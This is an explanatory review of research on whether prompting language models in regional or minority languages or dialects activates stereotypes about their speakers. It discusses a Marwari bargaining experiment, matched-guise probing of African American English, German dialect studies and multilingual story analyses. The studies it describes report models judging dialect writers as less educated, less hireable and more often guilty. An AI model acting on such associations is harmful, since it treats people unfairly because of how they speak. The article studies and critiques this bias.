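# Does instructing a language model in a regional or minority language activate stereotypes about its speakers?

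## Languages, speakers and stereotypes: what the claim says

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. People use these models in many languages, both to write and to carry out tasks such as buying, booking and negotiating. Researchers have noticed that a model can act differently when it is instructed in a different language. One proposed explanation is that a regional or minority language activates stereotypes about its speakers, and the model then acts in line with them.

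In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had language models haggle as buyer and seller over a single object, with the instruction "You speak and bargain only in [language]. Negotiate accordingly." Suppose, with invented prices, that the seller must not go below 40 coins and the buyer must not go above 60. They settle on 47 in English, but on 54 when both are told to speak Marwari, a language of Rajasthan in north-western India. Marwaris have a reputation across India as shrewd traders, and in the first version of their paper Sinha and colleagues concluded that the word "Marwari" had activated this stereotype. They left Marwari out of the revised version.

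A seven-coin rise in price does not by itself show that the stereotype caused it. The models may handle Marwari so poorly that one of them misread an offer, or any switch away from English might have moved the price as far. The rise might also be chance, since a model's answers vary from one run to the next. The stereotype also doesn't imply that either side should come out ahead, because both models received the same line. If speaking Marwari makes a bargainer shrewd, the buyer is as shrewd as the seller.

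The word "Marwari" refers to different people in different places. Inside Rajasthan, according to Nakatani's *Hometowns of the Marwaris, Diasporic Traders in India*, it covers anyone from the Marwar region, whatever their work. Elsewhere in India it means migrant traders from any part of Rajasthan, and most of the famous business families come from a different region, Shekhawati. In 1964 a monopolies commission counted Marwari firms as 10 of the 37 largest industrial houses under North Indian ownership. That success belongs to the history of some trading families, which a Marwari-speaking farmer near Jodhpur does not share.

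The reputation of Marwaris has also varied. In *Gandhian or Babylonian*, Komatsu contrasts the autobiographies and diaries of prominent Marwari traders, who presented themselves as simple and diligent, with a 1929 special issue of the magazine *Chand*, which painted Marwaris as greedy, stingy, backward and fast-living. A stereotype is a generalised belief about the members of a group, favourable or unfavourable, and there are several about Marwaris. "Shrewd" fits a seller who holds out for 54 coins, and "fast-living" fits a buyer who overpays. A researcher who picks the trait after seeing the price can explain almost any price, so the prediction has to be made before the price is known.

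### Models, prompts and agents

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, *pretraining*, they feed it a very large body of text, mostly from the web and books. The model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the piece that actually came next slightly more probable. This procedure does not separate a language from what writers have said about its speakers. If "merchant" often follows "Marwari" in the text, the model learns that pattern the same way it learns grammar.

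Afterwards, in *post-training*, developers train the model further on examples of instructions with good answers, and on ratings of its own answers, until it follows instructions and behaves acceptably. This can teach a model not to state a stereotype when someone asks for one, without necessarily removing the underlying association.

After training, a language model usually receives a *system prompt*, standing instructions given before the conversation that set things such as its role and language. An *agent* is a language model that takes actions over several steps towards a goal. In the haggling game, the system prompt sets out the rules and the price limit. The models take turns making offers, which a small program passes between them until they agree or the game ends.

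Language can enter such a set-up in more than one place. The *prompt language* is the language of the instructions, and the *interaction language* is the one the agent is told to use. A *community label* is an explicit name for a group or its language. In the line from Sinha and colleagues, the prompt language is English, the interaction language is Marwari, and the word "Marwari" is a community label. The agents therefore receive two cues, the name in an English sentence and then the Marwari sentences they exchange. A model that could barely write Marwari might still pick up the trader stereotype from the name, because English text about "Marwaris" is likely to be about business.

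### Regional, minority, low-resource

A *regional or minority language* has fewer speakers within a state than the state's main language. The label describes the language's social position, not its quality or total number of speakers. Gujarati, for example, is a regional language of India with tens of millions of speakers. A *dialect* is a variety of a language that differs from the standard form in vocabulary, grammar or sound, as Bavarian differs from standard German. The distinction between a language and a dialect depends partly on politics and habit, and many speakers of Marwari call their language Rajasthani.

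A *low-resource language* has little text available for training models, whether or not it is a minority language. Spanish is a minority language in the United States, but it is among the languages with the most text. Icelandic has few speakers and little text, although it is the main language of its country. Gujarati has its own newspapers and state government but still has far less text than English.

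Minority status matters to the claim because a larger population nearby has had the chance to form opinions about the *speaker community*, the people whom others associate with the language. Scarcity of text affects how well a model understands the language. Marwari is both a regional language and a low-resource one, so when agents behave oddly in it, either a stereotype or incomprehension could explain it, and an experiment that compares only Marwari with English cannot separate the two.

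### From the prompt to the training data

*Stereotype activation* is the hypothesis that a cue makes a model's output follow a stereotype about a group, though the task does not call for it. As a claim about causes it has four links:

1. a signal in the prompt, such as a community label or a passage in the language;
2. an association in the model between that signal and traits that people attribute to the speakers;
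3. a change in behaviour in the direction of those traits;
4. a source for the association in the training data.

The signal is the easiest to study, because the experimenter writes the prompt, but it is hard to change the signal and nothing else. Translating a whole prompt changes its length and exact meaning as well as its language, whereas replacing "Hindi" with "Marwari" in an English sentence changes one word. If the output changes after such a swap, the word made a difference, but the swap does not show which of the word's connotations was responsible, or whether the model merely performed poorly in the language it was told to use.

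To establish an association, a researcher has to show that the cue makes certain traits more likely in the model's output, or more prominent in its internal states, than a comparable cue does. The association may not affect the model's behaviour, just as people know many stereotypes they do not act on. A model that answers "business" when asked what Marwaris are known for is giving roughly the answer an encyclopedia would, and it may still bargain identically in every language.

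Evidence about behaviour has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't show what caused the behaviour. Even if prices move as the stereotype predicts over many games, the cause could be misread offers or longer conversations. Sinha and colleagues measured offers, prices and agreements. They inferred that a stereotype influenced these results and that it came from the training text.

The source of the stereotype is the hardest part of the claim for outsiders to test, because they can seldom see what a company trained its model on. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that they had no such access and could not test the idea directly. Even finding passages in the training data that portray Marwaris as shrewd would not settle the matter, because a corpus contains many stereotypes that never affect how a model bargains. Convincing evidence would require training a model without those passages, but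 otherwise identically, and finding that it bargains differently.

### What a change of language can change

Three different effects go by the name of stereotyping here, and evidence for one is easily taken for evidence for another.

The language of a prompt may change which stereotypes about other people appear in a model's output. If a user asks for a story about a moneylender once in English and once in Hindi, the moneylender might be Marwari in only one of the two stories. The language may also change how the model judges the person using it, as when a job application in Bavarian dialect gets a lower score than the same application in standard German. Or it may change how the model itself behaves, so that an agent told to speak Marwari bargains like the stereotypical Marwari trader.

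The claim about agents concerns how a model behaves when it uses a language, not how it judges the language's speakers. A model could mark down every Bavarian applicant and still perform just as well when it writes in Bavarian itself. In a game between two agents, though, both behaviour and judgement can affect the result. The Marwari-speaking seller may have held out for 54 coins, or the buyer may have expected a tough seller on reading Marwari and given in early. The final price is the same in both cases, and only the sequence of offers might show which happened.

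Some differences in how a model behaves across languages are appropriate. Hindi has a respectful word for "you", *aap*, and a familiar one, *tum*, and an agent that addresses a stranger as *aap* is speaking Hindi properly. Cultural adaptation of this kind follows a convention that speakers would recognise and that the conversation calls for. Offering a stranger less money because the conversation is in Punjabi is not adaptation of this kind, unless the agent's user asked for it. Haggling can be harder to judge because customs vary, and an opening offer that looks insulting in one market is routine in another. But a model's behaviour is not evidence of what those customs are, and Sinha and colleagues warn against reading their results as facts about how real communities negotiate.

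### The human precedents

Psychologists have studied how people judge speakers since around 1960, when Wallace Lambert and his colleagues in Canada devised the *matched guise*. Soukup quotes their procedure in *On matching speaker (dis)guises*. Four bilingual men each read a passage of philosophical prose twice, once in French and once in English, and two other men each recorded one filler reading. Listeners gave their reactions to the ten recordings, which the experimenters introduced as ten male voices. Each pair had the same speaker and content, so any difference between a man's French and English ratings had to come from the language. The method is easy to apply to language models, which can rate the same text in two varieties without a voice.

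Soukup describes a pilot study in Oman in which a man rated recordings of a woman speaking Arabic and Baluchi, a minority language there. He was not told that she was his aunt, but he recognised her and still rated her as much less educated, though a little more likeable, in Baluchi. This anecdote shows that such judgements can persist even when the listener knows the speaker, but it concerns only one man. Soukup's objection to the method has more weight. The method tends to treat one way of speaking as representative of one social group, although many people switch between varieties all day. This objection applies with some force to Marwari, because the language and the trading community only partly overlap.

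The nearest precedents for conduct are experiments in which bilingual people play the *prisoner's dilemma*. Two players each choose to cooperate or compete. Competing gives a player a better result whatever the other does, but both do worse if both compete than if both cooperate. In *Cultural Accommodation and Language Priming*, Akkermans, Harzing and van Witteloostuijn (2010) had 358 Dutch students play the game and found that earlier exposure to an English-speaking culture was associated with less cooperation when the game was in English. They argued that a foreign language activates behaviour that people link with it, most of all in those who have lived where it is spoken.

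Later results weaken that reading. In *Cooperating or competing in three languages*, Gargalianou, Urbig and van Witteloostuijn (2017) had 422 Dutch-speaking Belgians play a pricing game in Dutch, English or French. If culture were responsible, English should have made people more competitive than French. Participants behaved differently in the foreign languages than in Dutch, in ways that depended on gender, but English and French produced similar behavior. Moral choices also depended on whether the language was foreign, not on which language it was. In an experiment in *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014), participants considered sacrificing one man to save several others. Among those for whom Spanish was foreign, 40% accepted the sacrifice in Spanish and 18% in English, while among those for whom English was foreign, 47% accepted it in English and 19% in Spanish.

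Wang and Yip (2022), in *The foreign language effects on strategic behavior games*, favour a cultural explanation. Among 154 Chinese-speaking students, 36% "cooperated" in a prisoner's dilemma in Chinese and 21% in English, while a business version showed no significant gap. However, Wang and Yip describe cooperating as confessing to the crime, which is usually the selfish choice. If their coding matches that description, the students were more cooperative in English, the reverse of what the cultural account predicts.

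Language models handle some languages badly, so a low-resource language may affect a model somewhat as a foreign language affects a person. A good test of whether stereotypes change its behavior therefore keeps the language and removes the stereotype. Alvarez, Taylor and Gomez (2017), in *The effects of Hispanic bilinguals language use and stereotype activation on negotiations*, came close to doing this. In two experiments, Hispanic bilinguals in the United States negotiated better outcomes in English than in Spanish. In a third, with bilinguals in Mexico, where Spanish carries no such stereotype, the language made no difference. Bilinguals in the two countries surely differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the stereotype.

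An experimenter could keep the Marwari sentences but remove the name "Marwari", or set the same game in Mewari, a related language of southern Rajasthan whose speakers have no comparable reputation as traders. If the price rose in Marwari but not in Mewari, and the agents were equally fluent in both, the stereotype would become a serious explanation.

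## How models judge people by their language or dialect

Stereotypes about speakers show up most clearly when a model has to judge someone. Researchers give the model a text in a dialect and ask what the writer is like. These experiments test how the model judges other people, not how it behaves itself. But if a dialect evoked no stereotype even here, there would be little reason to expect one when an agent merely speaks it.

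### Matched-guise probing

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted Lambert's matched guise to language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, and called the result *matched-guise probing*. *Nature* published the study later that year. The method starts with pairs of texts that mean the same thing, one in African American English and one in standard American English. The study used 2,019 such pairs. African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar. Its unchanging "be", for example, marks something that happens regularly. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its partner begins "I am so happy".

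Hofmann and colleagues placed each text in an unfinished sentence, such as "A person who says [text] tends to be", and recorded the probability the model assigned to each adjective on a list as the next word. The prompts never mention race. The adjectives come from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies begun in 1933 in which Americans picked the words they thought best described various ethnic groups. Small changes in wording can shift a model's probabilities unpredictably, so the researchers averaged the results across several unfinished sentences.

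For an adjective x and one unfinished sentence, the score is

q(x) = (1/n) × Σ log( p(x | aᵢ) ÷ p(x | sᵢ) )

Here n is the number of pairs, aᵢ is the sentence containing the African American English text of pair i, and sᵢ is the same sentence with the standard text instead. The model gives the adjective x the probability p(x | aᵢ) after aᵢ and p(x | sᵢ) after sᵢ. Σ adds up the logarithms for all the pairs. A score above zero means the model links the adjective more strongly with African American English.

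For example, the score for the adjective "lazy" can be calculated from three pairs of texts, using invented probabilities. In the first pair, "lazy" has a probability of 3% after the African American English text and 1% after the standard text, so the ratio is 3 and its natural logarithm is 1.10. In the second, both probabilities are 2%, so the ratio is 1 and the logarithm is 0. In the third, they are 1% and 2%, so the ratio is 0.5 and the logarithm is −0.69. The score is the average of the logarithms, (1.10 + 0 − 0.69) ÷ 3, or about 0.14, so "lazy" is typically about 14% more probable after African American English.

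The score does not depend on how probable the word was to begin with. A rise from one in a million to two in a million counts as much as a rise from 10% to 20%. A model can therefore have a clearly positive score for "lazy" even if it never calls anyone lazy.

### African American English

Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Newer models have long since replaced them all. When the prompt named Black people, the adjectives GPT-4 linked with them most strongly included "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious". When the prompt instead quoted African American English, the most strongly linked adjectives included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". Hofmann and colleagues call the associations with the named group *overt* and those with the dialect *covert*.

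Post-training seems to have widened this gap by improving how the model described Black people when they were named, while barely changing its associations with African American English. GPT-3.5 was trained with human feedback, unlike its predecessor, GPT-3. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the top adjectives for Black people rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. For speakers of African American English, it was −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5, a difference small enough to be chance.

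The researchers then replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The models linked jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist least with African American English, and jobs such as cook, soldier and guard most. Overall, jobs more strongly linked with the dialect had lower prestige. The trend was clear in the older models, GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. In GPT-3.5 it was weak enough that it could have been due to chance, and OpenAI's interface did not supply enough probabilities to test it in GPT-4.

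In the court experiments, models had to convict or acquit someone accused of an unspecified crime. The only evidence was one of the tweets, which was unrelated to any crime but presented as the defendant's statement. The models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the statement was in African American English and in 62.1% when it was in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose a death sentence over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. Each decision was a comparison between the probabilities of two words, and a real case would contain facts about the crime. The results show the direction in which dialect shifts decisions when the model has no other evidence.

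Larger models predicted African American English text better than smaller ones did, yet their covert stereotypes were stronger. This counts against the explanation that the harsh judgements came from failing to understand the dialect, because in that case they should have softened as understanding improved.

Newer models also treat a group's dialect less favourably than the group itself. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, put yes-or-no questions to 19 models, including GPT-5. When the same self-introduction was in African American English, every model was less likely to call the writer hireable, by 31 percentage points on average. The dialect gap for "professional tone" was 77 points, but it is weaker evidence of a stereotype about people, because spellings such as "workin" also mark casual writing, and a model may call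 a text casual without rating its writer lower. In a separate experiment, Törnberg changed only the name in a short biography, and all 19 models favoured people with typically Black names, by 3 points on average.

A comparison between African American English and standard American English can't show whether a model is reacting to race or to the dialect's low prestige. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University therefore added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to the comparison. Most speakers of both are Black, but the standard variety has more prestige, so a difference in how models judge the two would be hard to attribute to race. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), the researchers wrote 260 groups of sentences with matched meanings and had ten open-weight models judge the writer as a tenant, a neighbour and a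 roommate. They found that the models associated different dialects with different stereotypes.

Abdullah told Smith (2026, *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*) that this bias is in the probabilities of words, not in the text the model finally writes, so ordinary tests of a model's answers miss it. This is a good reason to look at probabilities, but it leaves open whether the bias would ever change the answers that a landlord using such a model sees.

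### Seven German dialects

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) examines Germany, where more than 40% of people speak a regional dialect. It covers Low German, North Frisian, Saterfrisian, Ripuarian, Rhine Franconian, Alemannic and Bavarian. Germany recognises Low German and both kinds of Frisian as regional or minority languages, so the study covers more than dialects in the narrow sense.

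The researchers took 50 Wikipedia articles written in each variety, 350 texts in all. GPT-4o translated them into standard German, and a native speaker checked and corrected every translation. The researchers drew six traits from surveys and earlier research on how Germans see dialect speakers: careless, closed-minded, friendly, rural, temperamental and uneducated. They tested ten models: OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and nine open models, including large and small versions of Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse.

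Every prompt described two people, Writer A and Writer B, one of whom wrote in dialect. The prompts for *dialect usage* included a passage by each writer. The prompts for *dialect naming* had no passages, only descriptions of the writers, for example that one "writes in Alemannic German dialect" and the other "writes in standard German".

In the association task, the model received ten adjectives, five for a trait and five for its opposite, and assigned each to either the dialect writer or the standard writer. The score is the share of the dialect writer's adjectives that fit the stereotype, plus the share of the standard writer's adjectives that fit its opposite, minus 1. If the dialect writer gets four words for "uneducated" and one for "educated", and the standard writer gets the reverse, the score is 4/5 + 4/5 − 1 = 0.6. A score of 1 means that every assignment matched the stereotype,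 0 means no pattern, and −1 means that every assignment contradicted it.

In the decision task, the model wrote a short profile of each writer and then assigned each of them one of two options. For example, it decided which writer would become a farmworker and which a psychiatrist, or which would buy a house among skyscrapers and which a house near open fields. A choice that fitted the stereotype scored +1 and the opposite choice scored −1, so an average of 0.5 means that 75% of choices were stereotypical.

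Ten models, six traits and two ways of presenting the dialect gave 120 combinations per task. Scores differed significantly from zero for 113 combinations in the association task and 117 in the decision task. When given passages, GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for "uneducated" in the association task, the highest possible score. It scored 0.91 in the decision task, meaning it gave the dialect writer the job requiring less education about 19 times in 20. Larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family. In the decision task with passages, the larger model was more biased in all 22 comparisons where size made a significant difference.

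The prompts made some of these associations easy to produce. If a model must call one of two strangers "rural" based only on how they write, it is reasonable to pick the one who writes Bavarian, because these dialects are more common in the countryside. Calling that writer "uneducated" is harder to justify, because both strangers had apparently written the same encyclopedia article.

Friendliness was the exception among the traits. Germans tend to see dialect speakers as friendlier than others, and the models' decisions matched this stereotype. But when the same models assigned adjectives, 9 of the 14 significant results linked the dialect writer to unfriendly words such as "hostile". The adjectives a model assigns therefore don't reliably predict its decisions, even about the same trait.

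Bui and colleagues used the same six traits for all seven dialects and got similar scores for each. The models may therefore apply one general stereotype to people who write in dialect, rather than a separate one to Bavarians or North Frisians. The Marwari explanation requires a more specific stereotype that associates trading with Marwaris but not with neighbouring communities.

### Naming a dialect and using it

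The haggling agents received the name "Marwari" and Marwari sentences together, whereas the German study tested the community label and the language separately. In the association task, the label and the language produced significantly different scores in 44 of 60 comparisons, and the label produced the stronger bias in about 70% of those. In the decision task, the scores differed significantly in 52 of 60 comparisons, and the label produced the stronger bias in 88% of those.

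So a model can apply a stereotype about a dialect's speakers without reading any of the dialect. This suggests that in the haggling game, the word "Marwari" in the English instruction could matter more than the Marwari sentences that follow. But this experiment favored labels, because a prompt containing only labels gave the model nothing else on which to base its choice, whereas a passage about a river or a politician gave it other information.

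In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by adding a dialect label without changing the text. They asked Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model to rate each tweet in Hofmann and colleagues' 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models saw either one tweet at a time or both tweets of a pair, and some prompts stated which dialect each tweet was in.

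When the models saw one tweet at a time, the dialect label made little difference to bias overall, and it reduced the bias of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3. When they saw both tweets, the label increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI model. The label seems to matter most when the models can compare the tweets. Kondapally and colleagues write that naming the dialect intensifies bias across all models and traits, but these results don't support so broad a claim.

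Even without labels, DeepSeek-V3's average effect size was about 52% larger when it saw the tweets side by side than when it saw them separately. Effect size here means the difference in ratings relative to how much that difference varied between pairs. Bui and colleagues always presented two writers together, so the high scores they found may partly reflect the format. A model also compares people directly when a recruiter asks it to rank applicants, but usually not when it negotiates with a single opponent.

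These results seem to contradict Hofmann and colleagues, who found that explicit mention made the models' associations more favourable. However, their explicit prompts named a race, while the German prompts named a dialect. Bui and colleagues note that developers' safety work often concentrates on problems such as racism and sexism and largely overlooks dialect. If this explains the difference, the label "Marwari" is probably more like "Bavarian" than "Black", and post-training may have done little to suppress the stereotypes associated with it. But this explanation is incomplete, because the label in the tweet experiment, "AAVE" (African-American Vernacular English), also refers to race.

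### Prejudice or mismatch?

Causal Map's *Hofmann et al* (2024), a commentary on matched-guise probing, objects that the surrounding prompt is always in standard English, so only the quotations in African American English stand out. The model may be reacting to the switch in dialect, perhaps because texts that switch in this way include many courtroom scenes from crime dramas.

The commentary illustrates this with a thought experiment. Suppose a model judges a Russian speaker more harshly than a Polish speaker when the prompt quoting them is in Polish, but judges the Polish speaker more harshly when the prompt is in Russian. The model can't be prejudiced in favour of each over the other, so the test must have measured the effect of switching languages. Nobody ran this experiment for the commentary, which holds that the possibility of such a result is enough. That possibility shows that the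 method could mislead, but only an actual reversal would show that it did. The commentary accepts that a switch into African American English might also trigger a specific racial stereotype.

Several designs address at least part of the objection. Bui and colleagues replaced the dialect passages with standard German that they had damaged. Each word had a 50% chance of being altered, by changing a letter or by deleting, inserting or replacing a word. Damaged text stands out too, but all the models showed more bias against real dialect than against damaged text on every trait except "friendly". Hofmann and colleagues tested whether a general bias against dialects, or against any departure from standard English, could explain their results, and concluded that neither could.

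The instructions in the German prompts were in English, so the standard German passage differed from the language of the prompt just as the dialect passage did. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because standard German is far more common in training text and may stand out less than dialect. The naming condition avoids the problem because it described each writer in English and quoted nothing, and the bias there was usually stronger.

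Researchers can use speech to compare accents while keeping the words identical. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports a University of Washington study in which speakers with different accents read the same script. Google's and OpenAI's models gave the Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower scores than the American and British ones. Unusual spelling or grammar cannot explain that gap, but poorer recognition of some accents might.

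The most direct test, which the commentary proposes, would be to write the whole prompt in African American English and see whether models then rate the standard English quotation lower. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (Wu, Emami and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the ratings would not simply reverse. It found that six models preferred to continue a text in standard English even when everything before it was in African American English, so standard English seems to remain their default. But the paper measured which continuation a model prefers, not how it judges a speaker, so the proposed experiment would still be worth running.

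### From quoted strangers to users

People who write to a chatbot in dialect usually want help. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) argue that it is unclear how dialect bias in a model carries over to a chatbot built on it, and that existing tests are not easily adapted to chatbots. An earlier study, described in AIhub's *Linguistic bias in ChatGPT* (2024), came closer to ordinary use by sending ChatGPT messages in different varieties of English, written as the user's own words rather than as quotations, and examining the replies. According to Kondapally and colleagues' summary of that study, some varieties got worse answers, partly because the model understood them less well. The same user can be harmed both by this poor comprehension and by prejudice.

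An informal 2026 test of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 suggests that models can stereotype people without treating them very differently. In the models' stories, a character called José earned about $42,000 and one called Wei about $111,000. When users with those names asked for help with a budget, the models assumed the same income for both. In another trial, one user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and another mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Gemini estimated that the first earned roughly ten times as much as the second, but its salary advice to the two differed by only about 2%.

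The models did treat users differently on other requests. Users who included an emoji and an exclamation mark when asking for a book were more likely to get romance, and those who asked bluntly were more likely to get science fiction or thrillers. The models seem to act on their assumptions when doing so would look like personal service, but not when it would look like discrimination. The test shows that a model can hold a stereotype without acting on it, but it does not show that these models treat dialect speakers equally, because nobody in it wrote in a dialect. Models might or might not act on stereotypes when bargaining, since a tough opening offer can look like either unfair treatment or good negotiating.

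Style also matters less when a model has the facts of a case to judge. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had models rewrite each of a set of real complaints from American bank customers in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social classes. Three AI systems then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing. Styles associated with older, better-educated and wealthier people did slightly better, but in the final test no gap in monetary awards exceeded half a percentage point. Changing the relevant facts affected the decisions at least 49 times as much as changing the style.

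Hofmann and colleagues found gaps of five to seven points in court cases that contained no relevant facts. The two studies used different models and different kinds of language, so comparing them does not show how much the facts reduce the bias. Still, together they make it risky to use the court percentages to predict how a system would behave when given real evidence.

Priest also found that two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Priest could separate the causes in only one system, where consistent effects of the writer's supposed background accounted for about 1.6% of the variation between versions of a complaint. Most of the rest came from incidental wording, the order of the options, the model that did the rewriting, and chance. Someone who compared a single complaint in two styles could easily mistake these other effects for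 prejudice.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be fair. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) tested three remedies in a small replication of the work on African American English, using 15 pairs of sentences, eight questions about the writer and three models. The first remedy gave the model the role of an unbiased analyst who judges only content. The second told it to reason step by step about whether it was judging what the person said or how they said it. In the third, one model answered, another criticised the answer for unsupported assumptions, and another revised it.

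Another model then scored every answer for bias from 1 to 10. The table shows the average score for answers about African American English writers minus the average for standard English writers, so a smaller number means more equal treatment.

| Model | No remedy | Fairness role | Step-by-step reasoning | Critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
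| Llama 3.2 | 1.19 | 1.47 | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 | −0.04 |

The fairness role cut the gap by two thirds for Claude Haiku and widened it for Llama 3.2. The models' answers changed in the same directions. Given a choice between software engineer and janitor, Claude Haiku picked engineer for 1 of the 15 African American English writers without the role and for 6 with it. Llama 3.2 judged 7 of the 15 trustworthy enough for an important task without the role and only 4 with it. With step-by-step reasoning, the number fell to 2, compared with 14 of the 15 standard English writers.

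The experiment is too small to rank the remedies with confidence. Each average rests on about 120 answers whose scores varied widely, so chance could have produced the rise from 1.19 to 1.47. Chance is a less likely explanation for the fall from 2.03 to 0.67. Some of Claude Haiku's improvement under step-by-step reasoning came from refusing to answer. Refusing is reasonable when someone asks for a stranger's likely name, but it does not show that the association has gone. The pairs were also imperfectly matched. In one, "exhausted" became "tired as hell", which changes the tone as well as the dialect. The judge was itself a language model and may have the same stereotypes it was used to detect.

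Changing the model instead of the prompt has also had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to give both tweets in a pair the rating it had originally given the standard one. When the model rated tweets separately, the training reduced the gap for about half of the traits and widened it for others. The improvement was less reliable when the model compared two tweets directly, where the bias had been worst before training.

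Developers can also remove the cue before the model makes its decision. Priest had GPT-4o mini rewrite every complaint in one plain, polite style and then decide on the rewritten version. This cut its education gap by 94% and its social class gap by 87%, while its decisions remained about as sensitive to the facts. With another system, the same rewriting reversed two gaps, so the groups that had done slightly better did slightly worse. Rewriting may suit a complaints office, which needs only the facts, but it is no use for an agent instructed to speak Marwari, because the language is part of the task.

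## How the prompt language changes the stereotypes in a model's text

The dialect experiments kept the instructions in one language and varied how a quoted person wrote. Asking for a story in Hindi instead of English changes the language of the instructions, and may change the characters. If the language of the instructions could not change which stereotypes appear in a story, it would be less likely to change how an agent behaves. But a change in the stories would not show that an agent bargains like the stereotype of a Marwari trader when it speaks Marwari.

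### Stereotypes in 650,000 stories

In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write stories in English, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Ukrainian, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as "Jewish", "widowed" or "low income", and one situation, such as playing chess or going to jail. With 79 attributes and 36 situations, each model wrote 2,844 stories per language, for a total of about 650,000 across all models and languages. Native speakers translated the prompts by hand.

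The prompts asked for about 200 words with plenty of detail about the character's background, so a model told only that the character was Jewish had to make up an age, a job and an income. Three language models, two of which were also among the 23 writers, then read each story and recorded 19 attributes, including age, religion, education and profession. Le Jeune and colleagues used the majority answer and counted an attribute as "unknown" if there was no clear evidence for it. They checked 30 of the English and French stories themselves, but none in the other eight languages. The majority answer contradicted theirs in 4.8% of cases and was "unknown" in another 8.7% where they had found an answer.

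The next step was to find attributes that occurred together unusually often. The measure for this is called *lift*:

Lift(a, b) = P(b | a) ÷ P(b)

P(b | a) is the share of characters with the fixed attribute a who also have attribute b, and P(b) is the share of all characters in the comparison who have b. As an invented example, suppose one model writes 216 stories in one language about characters of six religions, 36 for each religion. Of the 216 characters, 27 (12.5%) work in finance, and of the 36 Jewish characters, 12 (33.3%) do. The lift, P(b | a) ÷ P(b), is 33.3 ÷ 12.5, or about 2.7. A lift of 1 would mean that Jewish characters work in finance at the same rate as all characters in the comparison.

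Small numbers can produce a high lift by chance. Le Jeune and colleagues therefore used Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely such an uneven result would be if the two attributes were unrelated. In the example, an even spread would make four or five of the 27 characters in finance Jewish, and the test gives the probability of finding 12 or more. They first tested whether two kinds of attribute, such as religion and profession, were related, and then tested each combination. They kept combinations that were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests and had a lift of at least 2.

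This method can find a stereotype even when no single story is offensive. In the example, a third of the Jewish characters work in finance, but a reader who saw only one story about a Jewish banker would have no reason to object. Multiple-choice tests can miss such patterns. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7% on BBQ, a standard bias test of this type, yet it and all the other models produced harmful associations in their stories.

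The method found 1,580 associations in total. Many are harmless, such as that between being over 65 and being retired. To identify the harmful ones, the researchers asked 247 people in the United Kingdom whether the associations reinforced harmful stereotypes, with about eight people rating each. The 15% with a median rating of at least 4 out of 5 counted as harmful, and each model produced between 20 and 45 of them. In 12 models, characters who worked in business, finance or law were disproportionately Jewish. In all 23 models, non-binary characters disproportionately worked in the arts.

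### Different languages, different characters

When Le Jeune and colleagues analysed each language separately, about half of the harmful associations that a model produced appeared in at most two of the ten languages. They dropped the minimum lift for this analysis, but at least two models had to produce an association for it to count. In English, Latin American immigrants were less educated than other characters. A link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages associated with developing countries. Other associations appeared in all ten languages. For example, characters in administrative support jobs were disproportionately women.

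The languages also formed groups with similar stereotypes. French, Italian and Dutch shared many harmful associations, including one about immigration. The similar politics of immigration in Western Europe might explain this overlap. Common linguistic ancestry does not explain it, because Dutch is a Germanic language, while French and Italian are Romance languages.

The one-half figure probably exaggerates how specific the stereotypes are to particular languages, because an association that narrowly misses statistical significance in a language counts as absent from it. Each model wrote only 36 stories per fixed attribute in each language, so a mild stereotype could be equally strong in all ten languages yet pass the significance test in only two. Combining the results of all 23 models reduces this problem. In that analysis, which included harmless associations, 22% of the associations were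 still concentrated in little more than one language, and 15% were spread almost evenly across nine or ten.

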